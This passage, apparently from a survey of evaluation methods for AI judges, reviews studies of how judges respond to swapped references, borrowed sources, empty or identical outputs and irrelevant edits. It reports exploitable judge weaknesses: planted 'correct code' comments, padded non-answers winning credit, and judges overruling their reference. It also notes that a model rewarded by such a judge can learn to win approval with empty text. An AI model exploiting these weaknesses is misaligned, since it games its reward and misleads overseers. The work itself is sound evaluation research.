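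Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction and compared the average score for each prompt's responses with the average human rating. The correlation was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts and fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 without them. The models' scores no longer showed which prompts had received good answers. This fits the explanation of Xu's result given above. A reward model can often rank several attempts at one problem without access to the problem, but it needs the questions to compare answers to different problems. An investigator who withholds the question should therefore check whether each output passes, not only which output ranks first.

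### Swapping the reference answer

When a judge grades against a reference answer, swapping that reference for another changes which verdicts are correct. *Judging Against the Reference* tested thirteen judges this way on questions from four public datasets. Its random swaps replaced the reference with another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a different person's name or a different number. Its plausible swaps used wrong answers written by GPT-5.

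They also prepared two candidate answers to each question, one matching the original reference and the other matching the new reference. Pairing each reference with each candidate gives four combinations. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts by three of the judges after random swaps on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Reference shown | Candidate matches | Correct verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5-72B | GPT-5 |
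|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Approve | 94.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Original | Swapped | Reject | 98.5 | 88.1 | 97.1 |
| Swapped | Original | Reject | 91.7 | 64.6 | 92.6 |
| Swapped | Swapped | Approve | 26.8 | 74.9 | 98.7 |

GPT-4o rejected 73% of the candidates that matched the swapped reference, although it only had to check whether two answers were the same. Qwen-2.5-72B made fewer of these mistakes, but it also approved 35% of the candidates that contradicted the swapped reference, and 77% of such candidates on SciQ, a set of science questions. A single accuracy figure would not have shown that GPT-4o's errors were mostly wrong rejections while Qwen-2.5-72B erred in both directions.

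The judges relied on their own knowledge of the original answers over the swapped reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference was the actor Bing Russell. A judge that had to reason before its verdict noted that the candidate matched the reference, but concluded that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, so it marked the candidate incorrect. The researchers read 50 explanations from cases where requiring this reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had overruled the reference.

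Other results fit this account. The judges did worse when the new reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, perhaps because they could reject a famous name with more confidence. They did better on facts that change quickly, where their memorized answers were less reliable.

Whether the judges were wrong to overrule the reference depends on what we want from them. They were told to grade against it, and a developer whose reference is newer than the model needs them to follow it. But a reference that names an actor as Mowgli's enemy looks like a clerical error, and a careful human grader might object to it too. Plausible swaps are less open to this complaint, and they lowered accuracy less. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o's accuracy was 37.3 points lower with random swaps than with the original references, and 13.0 points lower with plausible swaps.

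Better instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced the loss caused by random swaps to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason first increased the loss caused by random swaps to 40.3 points but reduced the loss caused by plausible swaps to 8.1. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. Not all judges have this weakness, so developers who rely on references that may conflict with a model's own answers need to test their own judge.

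The four pairings don't fully isolate spurious approval, because a judge may approve the original answer against a swapped reference when its background knowledge confirms that the answer is true. An investigator could add a fifth pairing in which the candidate matches neither the original reference nor the swapped one, so that neither the reference nor the truth would justify approval.

### No source, the wrong source and the right source

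Kumar and colleagues directly compared removing the evidence with replacing it. They used RAGTruth, a collection of AI assistants' answers based on retrieved passages, in which human annotators had marked the errors. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to list the defects in each answer. A "blind" judge received only the answer, while an "informed" judge also received the passages. In the placebo condition, the judge received passages of the same length, from the same task, that belonged to another answer.

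In one example, the question was how much people typically pay to build another storey onto their home. The assistant replied that it could not tell from the passages, although one of them gave a range of $100–$300 per square foot. The judge found nothing wrong with this answer in three separate runs without the passages, but caught the error when it could see them. Without the passages, the answer's cautious wording was evidently enough for the judge to approve it.

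Across the whole sample, though, the blind judge's more striking fault was that it complained too much.

| Source shown to the judge | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| Another answer's source | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The true source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

These counts are high partly because the judge reviewed each answer three times, and a complaint counted if it appeared in any review. The samples of error-free answers were also small, with 100 in the run without a source and 50 in the placebo run. Even so, the judge clearly behaved differently with the wrong source than with no source.

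The share of errors the judge found also rose with the wrong source, from 60.7% to 76.1%. The borrowed passages contained no information about the answer's errors, so they can't have helped the judge find them. Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise to the judge flagging more of the text, with some of the extra flags landing on errors by chance. Measuring only the share of errors found would have made irrelevant evidence appear to improve the judge.

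The judge's complaints were in free text, so the researchers used a small language model to decide which of them pointed at a marked error. They ran a negative control on this model too, pairing the judge's reviews with marked errors from other items. The model wrongly found a match in 3 of 300 pairs on RAGTruth and in none of 298 on a set of news summaries, so it was not simply crediting any complaint that sounded right.

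A stronger judge did not make up for the missing source documents. On a separate set of 1,100 claims, Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

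### When the question makes a judge harsher

Kumar and colleagues found that a baseline that withholds the source but keeps the question can distort the result. They used HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct answers with invented ones, and counted how often the judge wrongly flagged a correct answer.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| The question | 54% |
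| The question and the supporting knowledge | 15% |

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and use it as a reference. If so, the judge behaved as it did in the swapped-reference study, except that here it had not been given a reference to overrule. They could not isolate the cause, because the prompt's wording also differed between the versions with and without the question. An investigator can avoid that problem by removing only the question's text and leaving its heading in the prompt.

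A genuine reference answer can have a similar effect. On news summaries, the judge flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it also had a good human-written summary. An article can have many acceptable summaries, and the judge seems to have flagged sentences because the human summary left them out. But on HaluEval's questions, which each have one right answer, a reference made the judge more accurate. So replacing a source with a reference answer does not necessarily give the judge equivalent evidence.

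These findings deserve some caution. Before the runs, Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions as 83 clauses with pass marks. Only 32 of the 81 clauses they tested met their mark, and most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed. They expected the share of errors found with a placebo source to be within 3 points of the share found without a source, but it was 15 points higher. They also expected balanced accuracy to fall by at least 0.10 when the judge didn't see the question, but it rose by 0.145. They correctly predicted that a placebo source would increase false complaints. The placebo result comes from one dataset and one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is no longer a recent model. It is good evidence that a wrong source can make a judge harsher, but the size of the effect may be very different for another judge.

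### Counting unfounded rejections as well as approvals

A judge can pass a negative control for spurious approval by approving few answers when it has no evidence, yet still make unfounded criticisms. The RAGTruth judge became more critical when given the wrong source, and its additional complaints were no better founded than approvals would have been. Missing evidence can make a judge more lenient or more critical, and the same judge may approve a cautious-sounding answer and reject a correct one.

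Suppose two code-review judges each approve 5% of patches that come with a log from a different patch. The first marks the rest "cannot verify". The second claims that most of them contain errors, although nothing in the log or the code shows any. The approval rates are the same, but only the first judge is behaving properly. The investigator should therefore count approvals, claims of error and "cannot verify" verdicts separately. Unfounded claims of error are easiest to count on outputs known to be correct, because a judge that claims to find errors in everything will sometimes be right about a bad output.

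A judge given a borrowed document may be accurate in saying "the document does not mention this price", but the document can't support the claim "this price is wrong". Kumar and colleagues scored complaints against the original annotations, so some of the 20.9 false complaints per answer may have been fair comments on the passages the judge was given. A "cannot verify" option would have separated these from invented defects.

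Unfounded rejections can do damage when another model acts on them. In a further experiment, Kumar and colleagues had models write 1,080 responses to instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. A judge reviewed each response without seeing the instruction, and the model that had written the response revised it based on the judge's complaints. A program then checked the requirements. The revisions fixed 90 requirements that the original responses had missed, but broke 331 that they had met. When the researchers asked the models to revise without giving them any complaints, the models fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 broken requirements as violated. Edits elsewhere in the response broke the other 146.

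## Controls with empty or identical outputs

An investigator can also change the output itself, rather than the source or reference answer the judge checks it against, so that there is nothing in the output to approve. A judge that scores outputs one at a time gets an answer that is empty, irrelevant or evasive, and should give it no credit. A judge that compares two outputs gets the same text twice and should declare a tie. Nobody has to label these items, because the correct verdict follows from how the investigator built them.

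### Outputs that deserve no credit

An empty output tests whether the judge, or the parser that reads its verdict, approves by default. A fluent answer to a different question is as long and polished as a normal output, so it also tests whether the judge approves outputs for their length and polish. A non-answer has these features and is also on topic. It might restate the question, mention related facts and ask for more details without answering. A judge that rejects every empty output could still give credit to a non-answer.

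The task must also require something that the null output lacks. For example, if a question rests on a false premise, declining to answer may be correct, in which case approval would not be spurious.

Even a grader with no AI model in it can fail this test. τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, mainly checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In some tasks the customer wants a refund for a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. The database should not change, so an agent that never replies to the customer also passes.

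AI judges can also give partial credit to non-answers. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) had a model predict how 14 historical autobiographers behaved in passages the model had not seen. Five AI judges compared each prediction with the real passage and scored it from 1 to 5. A refusal should have scored 1, a wrong prediction 2, and a prediction in the right area with the wrong outcome 3. Gulaya later searched for phrases such as "no specific information" and found 192 refusals. Most averaged 1.5 or less, but 9.4% averaged at least 2, and 3.1% at least 3. One refusal that included related facts scored 2.8, well above the 2 that a wrong prediction should have received.

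When the model had only the question, longer responses also tended to score higher (correlation 0.60). The correlation was close to zero when the model also had facts about the person. Gulaya attributes the pattern to hedging, loosely related facts and offers to clarify the question, which the judges treated as engagement.

This evidence does not show that length itself led to the credit, because the model happened to write these responses and the longer ones may also contain more of a real prediction. In a separate calibration test, Gulaya added generic padding to a correct passage. The three Claude judges still gave it 5, while GPT-4o's average fell from 5.00 to 3.35, so these judges do not simply reward length. All four kinds of input in that test were at least partly correct, so it could not have revealed credit for non-answers. To measure that, an investigator could write matched short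 and long non-answers and mix them in with normal outputs. Any score above the minimum would be unearned, and the gap between the two versions would show the effect of length.

A model that receives its rewards from a judge with this weakness can learn to win approval with text that has no content.

### Identical pairs and blank pairs

A judge that compares two outputs must be able to declare a tie. Without that option, it has to choose between identical outputs, and the control can show only whether it tends to prefer the output in one position. As with "cannot verify", the investigator must also offer the tie option in normal runs.

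*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* measures how often a judge picks a winner when neither output gives it a reason to. It calls this rate "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. Three judges each compared 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers and 80 pairs in which both answers were empty or contained only blank space.

Llama-3.1-8B returned a tie for all 40 ordinary duplicates and chose a winner for all 80 empty or blank pairs. Pooling them gives a dark current of 80/120, or 0.667, which describes neither case because it depends entirely on the mix of inputs. With 80 duplicates and 40 blanks, it would have been 0.333. The true rate could be zero for a company whose systems always produce some text. If a company's agents sometimes crash and return nothing, the same judge would regularly pick a winner between two failures. The other two judges,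 Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, returned a tie for all 120 pairs.

### Splitting false preferences by order

All three judges therefore passed the test with ordinary duplicates. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same requirements on a checklist, and treated the answers in each pair as equal in quality. Each judge saw 60 such pairs in both orders, for 120 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B chose a winner in all 120, Qwen2.5-14B in 119 and Qwen2.5-32B in 31.

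Showing each pair in both orders helps explain these choices. A judge that picks the same answer both times has a stable preference for something in its content, while one that picks the same position both times has a positional preference. The study calls it a one-sided commitment when the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other. This test doesn't work with exact duplicates, because swapping two identical texts leaves the prompt unchanged.

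Let S, P and O be the numbers of stable, positional and one-sided pairs, out of N pairs in total. Each stable or positional pair produces two false preferences, and each one-sided pair produces one. With 2N comparisons, the rate of false preference is

(2S + 2P + O) / 2N = S/N + P/N + O/2N

The study's published figures give these counts:

| Judge | Stable | Positional | One-sided | Tied both times | False preferences |
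|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 120 of 120 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 119 of 120 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 31 of 120 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, for example, the formula gives (0 + 10 + 21)/120 = 0.258.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B have almost the same total number of false preferences, but nearly all of Llama's come from position. Qwen's are harder to interpret because a judge that picked a winner at random every time would also produce about as many stable pairs as positional ones. Qwen's counts of 27 and 32 therefore do not establish that it consistently preferred certain wording. Repeating each order several times would help separate real preferences from arbitrary choices.

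One-sided commitments can also hide a bias that combines content and position. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia et al., 2026) gave judges a list of which answer had won on each of five criteria. The judges could name an overall winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In 1,345 pairs, each answer won on at least one criterion, so the correct verdict was "underdetermined". Mistral-Small-24B wrongly named a winner in 119 of these pairs in one order and in 129 different pairs in the other. It chose the answer that had won more criteria, but only when that answer appeared first. All 248 pairs count as one-sided because the judge named a winner in only one order, so a check for only stable and positional preferences would have found none.

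Letting judges declare a tie can reduce full reversals when the order of the outputs is swapped, but increase total disagreement between the two orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested judges with and without an "Equal" option. In one setting, adding the option raised GPT-5-mini's total disagreement from 27.1% to 39.2% of pairs. With the option, it fully reversed its choice on 12.8% of pairs, and named a winner in one order but a tie in the other on a further 26.4%. Across the study's eight settings, total disagreement rose in six and full reversals fell in seven.

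### Biases that duplicates do not trigger

Some biases act only on differences between outputs, so a control that uses exact duplicates can't trigger them. For those biases, the control fails the shared-bias condition, as a control with a deleted test log also can.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested two AI judges on pairs of identical plain answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied on all 1,200 comparisons, and DeepSeek V4-Flash tied on all 400. The researchers then added source labels and similar citation formatting to one answer in each pair without changing its substance. Claude preferred the answer with citations in 50.9% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 47.2%. The order of the answers also began to affect the judges' choices. Testing only on identical text would have missed this position bias.

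Pan and colleagues found a similar gap. In their main test, six judges that did not reason before answering all correctly reported equality in all 289 pairs where the answers matched on every criterion, yet they named unsupported winners in between 9% and 81% of the pairs with conflicting criteria. Reasoning made a large difference. In a further test, three models with reasoning switched on committed only 2 violations in 9,720 judgments of conflicting criteria.

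### Telling the judge to tie more often

An obvious remedy for false preferences is to tell the judge to declare more ties. The dark current paper tested this on Qwen2.5-32B with a stricter prompt that called for a tie whenever two answers differed only in wording, style, fluency, length or other surface features. It also tested whether the judge could still recognise a better answer, using pairs in which one answer met every requirement the other did, plus at least one more.

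| Qwen2.5-32B | Original prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| False preference between equal answers | 0.258 | 0 |
| Better answer chosen, one extra requirement | 0.940 | 0.500 |
| Better answer chosen, five extra requirements | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The strict prompt eliminated false preferences, but the judge now missed half of the small differences, calling a tie each time. It never chose the worse answer with either prompt.

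Whether this is an improvement depends on which pairs the judge will compare. Suppose a false preference and a missed difference are equally harmful, and every pair that differs in quality differs by one requirement. If a share e of the pairs are equal in quality, the original prompt's error rate is 0.258e + 0.060(1 − e), and the strict prompt's is 0.500(1 − e). The strict prompt does better only if e is above about 0.63. It might suit a developer checking whether a minor update changed anything, but it would be a poor way to rank systems that usually differ a little.

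The first version of the study concluded that the prompt had changed the judge's criterion but not its ability to tell answers apart. The revised version withdraws that claim because the judge made no wrong choices under either prompt, which left few errors from which to estimate that ability.

Zhao and colleagues observed a similar drawback with newer judges. They tested five increasingly strict prompts on pairs of responses with the same final answer. One response in each pair had a complete chain of supporting evidence, while the other had citations but lacked a step. Two human annotators both preferred the complete response in 91 of 100 pairs.

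| Complete answer chosen | Least strict prompt | Second-strictest prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 79% | 15% |

In the last column, the judges were mostly following instructions, because the strictest prompt told them to declare a tie if the answers differed only in matters such as citations or the detail of the supporting reasoning. The losses by Claude and DeepSeek under the second-strictest prompt are more worrying, because that prompt allowed better support to break a tie. Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost distinctions by having the judge convert both answers into plain records without citations and then compare the records. The judges in the table chose the complete answer 97–100% of the time with this method, but it cost more than five times as much as a single call.

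### Clean results on 102 fresh tasks

The revised dark current study tested judges on 102 fresh tasks, with a neutral prompt and a strict one. No false preferences appeared in any of the four primary combinations of judge and prompt, though zero failures in 102 tasks can't rule out a true rate of a few per cent. The researchers also set a threshold for how often a useful judge should recognise a real difference. The judges met it with the neutral prompt, succeeding on 82.4% and 87.3% of tasks, but missed it with the strict prompt, at 58.8% and 79.4%. The strict prompt therefore made the judges less useful without any visible benefit, since no false preferences had been observed with the neutral prompt. Testing on duplicates alone would not have revealed this, because all four combinations would have had the same perfect result.

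A clean result in one setup also may not hold in another. When the researchers reran the benchmark items in a new configuration, they could not certify gpt-oss with the neutral prompt on duplicates.

Other material in the prompt can also affect whether a judge declares a tie. In an exploratory test on 32 coding tasks, the researchers asked judges to compare two programs that did the same thing. Qwen3.8 declared a tie every time. The researchers then added a third, faulty program and told the judge to compare only the first two. Qwen3.8's tie rate fell to 85.9% with the neutral prompt and 96.9% with the strict prompt, while gpt-oss still declared a tie every time. If a company's judge normally sees several candidates at once, the investigator should also test the duplicates among other candidates.

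## Edits that should not change a verdict, paired with edits that should

Empty and duplicate outputs can show that a judge approves without cause, but they rarely show which feature of an ordinary output led to its approval. To test one feature, such as length, formatting, order or a label naming the author, an investigator can change only that feature and rerun the judge. The edited output keeps any legitimate grounds for approval it had, so its approval alone is not evidence of a fault. The difference between the verdicts before and after the edit should be zero, which makes this test a null contrast-control in Hunter and colleagues' terms.

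### Changing one feature at a time

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* used 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong solution to each problem. The researchers deleted every comment, then made a single kind of change to all the solutions, such as adding the comment "correct code" or replacing the variable names with strings of 24 random letters. Neither change affects what a program does. For two of the judges, the table gives the percentage of Python solutions each one approved.

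| Change to the solution | GPT-4o, correct | GPT-4o, wrong | Llama 3.1 70B, correct | Llama 3.1 70B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 49.0 | 16.5 |
| Comment "correct code" | 92.2 | 49.0 | 83.3 | 41.9 |
| Random variable names | 87.3 | 44.6 | 50.0 | 18.1 |
| Comment that the author is a novice | 79.6 | 29.0 | 49.5 | 15.1 |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5 | 17.5 | 24.5 | 7.0 |

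The "correct code" comment raised GPT-4o's approvals by 7.5 points for correct solutions and 12.1 points for wrong ones. Someone who tested only correct solutions would have concluded that the comment made the judge more accurate. Both models date from 2024, so the effects may be smaller in current judges, but any judge still needs to be tested on both correct and wrong solutions.

Whether an edit is irrelevant depends on what the judge assesses. A comment that describes the wrong task doesn't stop the program from working, so it should not affect a verdict on correctness, but a reviewer checking whether the code is easy to maintain should object to it.

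When a judge compares two answers, the investigator also has to decide which answer to edit, because the same bias can raise accuracy when one answer is edited and lower it when the other is. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested seven ordinary language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. The typed models tended to mark down an answer with an invented citation. The median typed model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one.

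Adding any text to a prompt can also change a judge's verdict. Lukassen and colleagues appended notes saying, for example, that one assistant identified as Black or as a refugee, and a neutral note saying that it identified as a software engineer. For the median typed model, the identity notes changed about 3 verdicts in 100 more than chance would explain, and the neutral note about 4. The small effect evidently came from adding a note, not from the identity it mentioned.

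### Edits that change more than intended

Researchers often have a language model write the edits, and the model may change the meaning even when told to change only the style. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a model was told to lengthen scientific sentences without changing their claims, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. For 67.4% of the first 46 padded sentences, most readers thought one version claimed more than the other. Three revisions of the prompt did not stop this, but an automatic search for such phrases cut the figure to 10.9%. The researchers had also planned to add hedges as an irrelevant edit, but dropped the idea because a hedge weakens a claim.

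The largest effect that Lukassen and colleagues found may partly reflect the same problem. When the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. But both answers in each pair reached the correct result, and the worse one was worse mainly because it was less clear. An emotional rewrite can make the better answer less clear too, so some of the changed verdicts may be right. Some of the invented citations were also implausible, which may be a good reason for a judge to distrust the answer. The researchers would need human verdicts on the edited answers to know how much of either effect is bias.

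Some suspected causes of spurious approval are hard to change without changing something else. In the code study, adding eight unused functions raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's approval rate for wrong Python solutions from 36.5% to 53.4%. The judge may have treated the extra functions as a sign of sophistication, or it may have favoured longer code. An investigator could distinguish between these explanations by adding an equally long block of plain comments to another copy of each solution.

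### Why a judge that always approves passes

A judge that approves everything never changes its verdict, so it passes every test in which the verdict should stay the same. To catch it, the investigator also needs positive controls, which are edits that turn a good output into a bad one or the reverse.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* defines a rate for each kind of edit. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on item x, and J(Tx) its verdict after edit T:

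S = the probability that J(Tx) = J(x), when T leaves the correct verdict unchanged

R = the probability that J(Tx) ≠ J(x), when T changes the correct verdict

Invariance (S) measures how often a judge keeps its verdict after edits that should not change it. Construct sensitivity (R) measures how often the verdict changes after edits that should change it because they alter the construct, which is the quality the judge should assess. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it should change the verdict, since changing "some" to "all" can make a claim false, while a rewritten paragraph may keep its meaning. A judge that always approves has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that reverses its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1.

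Neither rate constrains the other. For any s and r between 0 and 1, a judge could repeat its original verdict with probability s after an irrelevant edit and otherwise reverse it. After an edit that changes the correct verdict, the same judge could reverse its original verdict with probability r and otherwise repeat it. No edit belongs to both kinds, so the two rules never conflict, and the judge has S = s and R = r. Every combination of S and R is therefore possible, so R cannot be inferred from S, even when S is perfect.

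The imaginary judge has to know which kind of edit it is seeing, so the proof shows what is possible, not how real judges behave. A more realistic bad judge might reverse a share f of its verdicts at random, whatever the edit. It would have S = 1 − f and R = f, so S + R would equal 1. A judge that distinguishes the two kinds of edit has S + R above 1.

### Comparing judges at equal invariance

If a judge gives grades, the choice of cut-off for turning them into verdicts can raise R but lower S. Comparing two judges by R alone can therefore favour the worse one. Suppose judge A reverses verdicts at random and its settings give R = 0.9 and S = 0.1. Judge B is better throughout, with an S that is 0.1 higher than judge A's at any given R, but its settings give R = 0.1 and S = 1.0. Judged by R alone, judge A appears nine times as sensitive, but judge B would have the higher R if both had the same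 S.

The August 2026 study therefore asked seven judges for grades and chose a cut-off for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or above. The judges had to decide whether claims in four domains went further than their evidence. One family of models wrote the edits, another checked them, and the judges came from other families, so that no family assessed its own work.

Three people independently read 478 pairs of sentences, without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited, to decide whether the edit changed the correct verdict. The study kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim and 96 of the 190 meant to be irrelevant. Most of the dropped edits in the second group were of two types on which the readers disagreed too often. Among the edits meant to overstate, 45 restated a single observation as a general property, but the readers judged only 26 of these to be stronger claims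 than the originals. If the study had kept the other 19, a judge that correctly left its verdict unchanged would have looked insensitive to overstatement.

| Judge | S | R, all overstatements | R, scope | R, strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
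| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the irrelevant edits and 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They could tell the two kinds apart, but they missed about two-thirds of the overstatements. All seven judges would have done well on a test of invariance alone. They might also have done well on a test of agreement with a benchmark's labels, since surface features predict many of those labels.

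The judges' invariance is only roughly equal because 0.90 was only a minimum. The two judges with the highest S also have the lowest R, so stricter cut-offs may explain part of their poor results. GLM-4.7-Flash's grades yielded only two usable cut-offs, which left little room to bring it closer to the others. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better.

### Wider claims and firmer claims

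The last two columns of the table separate two ways to overstate a claim. A scope edit makes the claim cover more cases, while a strength edit makes it more definite about the same cases. In one of the study's examples, a method "may improve performance in this basin". Extending the claim to all basins is a scope edit, while saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance is a strength edit.

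All seven judges detected scope edits more often, although for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. The average difference was 0.121, with a 95% interval from 0.052 to 0.189. Sentence length doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the scope edits tended to lengthen sentences and the judges graded longer sentences as slightly better supported, which should have made those edits harder to catch.

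Results for individual types of edit varied more than the two averages suggest. Judges noticed 44.5% of changes to a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of deleted hedges. The researchers count deleting the conditions under which a result held as a strength edit, but judges noticed 37.9% of these deletions, a higher rate than for two of the four types of scope edit. The researchers afterwards tried a different grouping, which accounted for more of the variation than scope and strength did. Reporting each type of edit separately is safer because the overall R depends on the mix of edits. In the abstract, the researchers also say that prompting for accuracy affects scope and strength in opposite directions, but they never ran that experiment.

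R also depends on how obvious the edits are. Lukassen and colleagues included one test in which the verdict should change. They broke the reasoning in the better of two answers, and a typed model called Jev 1.13 switched to the other answer in 98% of cases. A judge could pass that test and still miss a deleted hedge, so positive controls should include errors as small as those the judge has to catch in normal use.

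### Generating and checking edits automatically

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that produces both kinds of edit for a given judge. For edits that should not change the verdict, a language model changes a response's layout, paraphrases it, or makes it longer or shorter. For the positive control, called a label flip, the model keeps the topic and structure but makes the response deserve the opposite verdict. Another model checks that each rewrite has the intended label, and a person can then accept, correct or reject it.

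Records of an agent's work need more careful editing, because a change to one message can contradict a later message. One model plans the edits, another makes them, and a third keeps a summary of the altered story so that later edits stay consistent with it. Human reviewers still had to correct 14 of the 16 records in which the models were meant to insert a violation, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered. For the three benchmarks of single responses, the reviewers accepted every rewrite unchanged.

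Dev and colleagues tested four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how often, on average, the judges gave the expected verdict or score. FORTRESS and HarmBench concern harmful requests, and PERSUADE consists of school essays that the judges graded from 1 to 6.

| What the judges received | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
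| Layout changes, three types | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrases | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Label flips | 50.0% | 63.3% | Not tested |

On FORTRESS, the judges were right about most responses with a new layout but only half of those with a flipped label. The overall score gives label flips little weight because they are only one of eight tests. A judge that was right about every original and then never changed its verdict would score 87.5%, higher than any of the four judges.

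Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally cause more judge errors than paraphrases do. The evidence for this is weak. Most tests had about ten items, and on PERSUADE the judges did no better on exact duplicates than on most of the layout changes, so the layout changes may not have caused the errors. The tool also compares each verdict with the expected label rather than with the judge's verdict on the original. A judge that made the same mistake before and after a layout change would fail the test, even though the change had no effect on its verdict.

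The tests on agents' records are more informative because they included edits in both directions. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 records with an inserted violation and gave the right verdict on 15 of the 16 that the tool had edited to meet the requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 violations but was right about only 12 of the compliant records, so it would have looked like the better judge if the tests had included only violations.

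### Changes beyond chance and large enough to matter

A judge may change its verdict when it sees exactly the same prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that occurred without any edit. Let CR be the share of verdicts that stay the same on a plain repeat, and RR the share that stay the same after the edit. The excess is

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

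Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts when it judges the same items again, and an irrelevant cue would by itself change 20. Chance changes about 2 of those 20 back, which hides them, and changes about 8 of the other 80. The researchers would see 18 + 8 = 26 changes after the edit, so the excess E would be 0.26 − 0.10 = 0.16, while the true effect is 0.20. E can understate a bias, but it doesn't overstate one as long as chance changes verdicts equally often with and without the edit.

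They also set a margin for practical importance, calling a judge biased only if the whole 95% interval for E was above 0.05, or 5 extra verdicts in 100. If the whole interval was below 0.05, they reported no bias, and otherwise they called the result unclear. Under this rule, a trivial effect does not count as bias just because the experiment was large, and a judge is not cleared just because the experiment was noisy. Solar Decide had the fewest biases of any typed model, three in twelve tests, but seven of its other results were unclear, and it changed about one verdict in ten when the input was repeated unchanged.

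By this standard, the typed models were biased in three to eight tests each. Emotional tone and answer order affected all eight models. The five ordinary language models from 2026 showed no bias from order, which changed at most 6 in 100 of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also showed no bias from claims that most people preferred an answer or that a famous model had written it, although claimed majorities still changed 6 in 100 of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance. However, all five marked down the better answer when it contained padding. A developer who relies on the older literature might guard against order effects and overlook padding.

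The median typed model looked more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests by RR alone, but in only three by E, which corrects for chance. The count fell because the typed models rarely changed a verdict by chance.

Counting changed verdicts can also miss edits that influence a judge without reversing its verdict. In the tests of citations, order, majority claims and tone, the median typed model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts without changing the verdict. These shifts are harmless if a company uses only the verdict, but not if it uses the probability as a training reward.

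### When the fault is outside the judge

A judge can approve a false answer because the evidence it receives is misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studies a research assistant for a historical archive. A search for the year 1920 matched 4,772 documents, but the search tool fetched at most 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". Neither the assistant nor a judge reading that text could know there were more.

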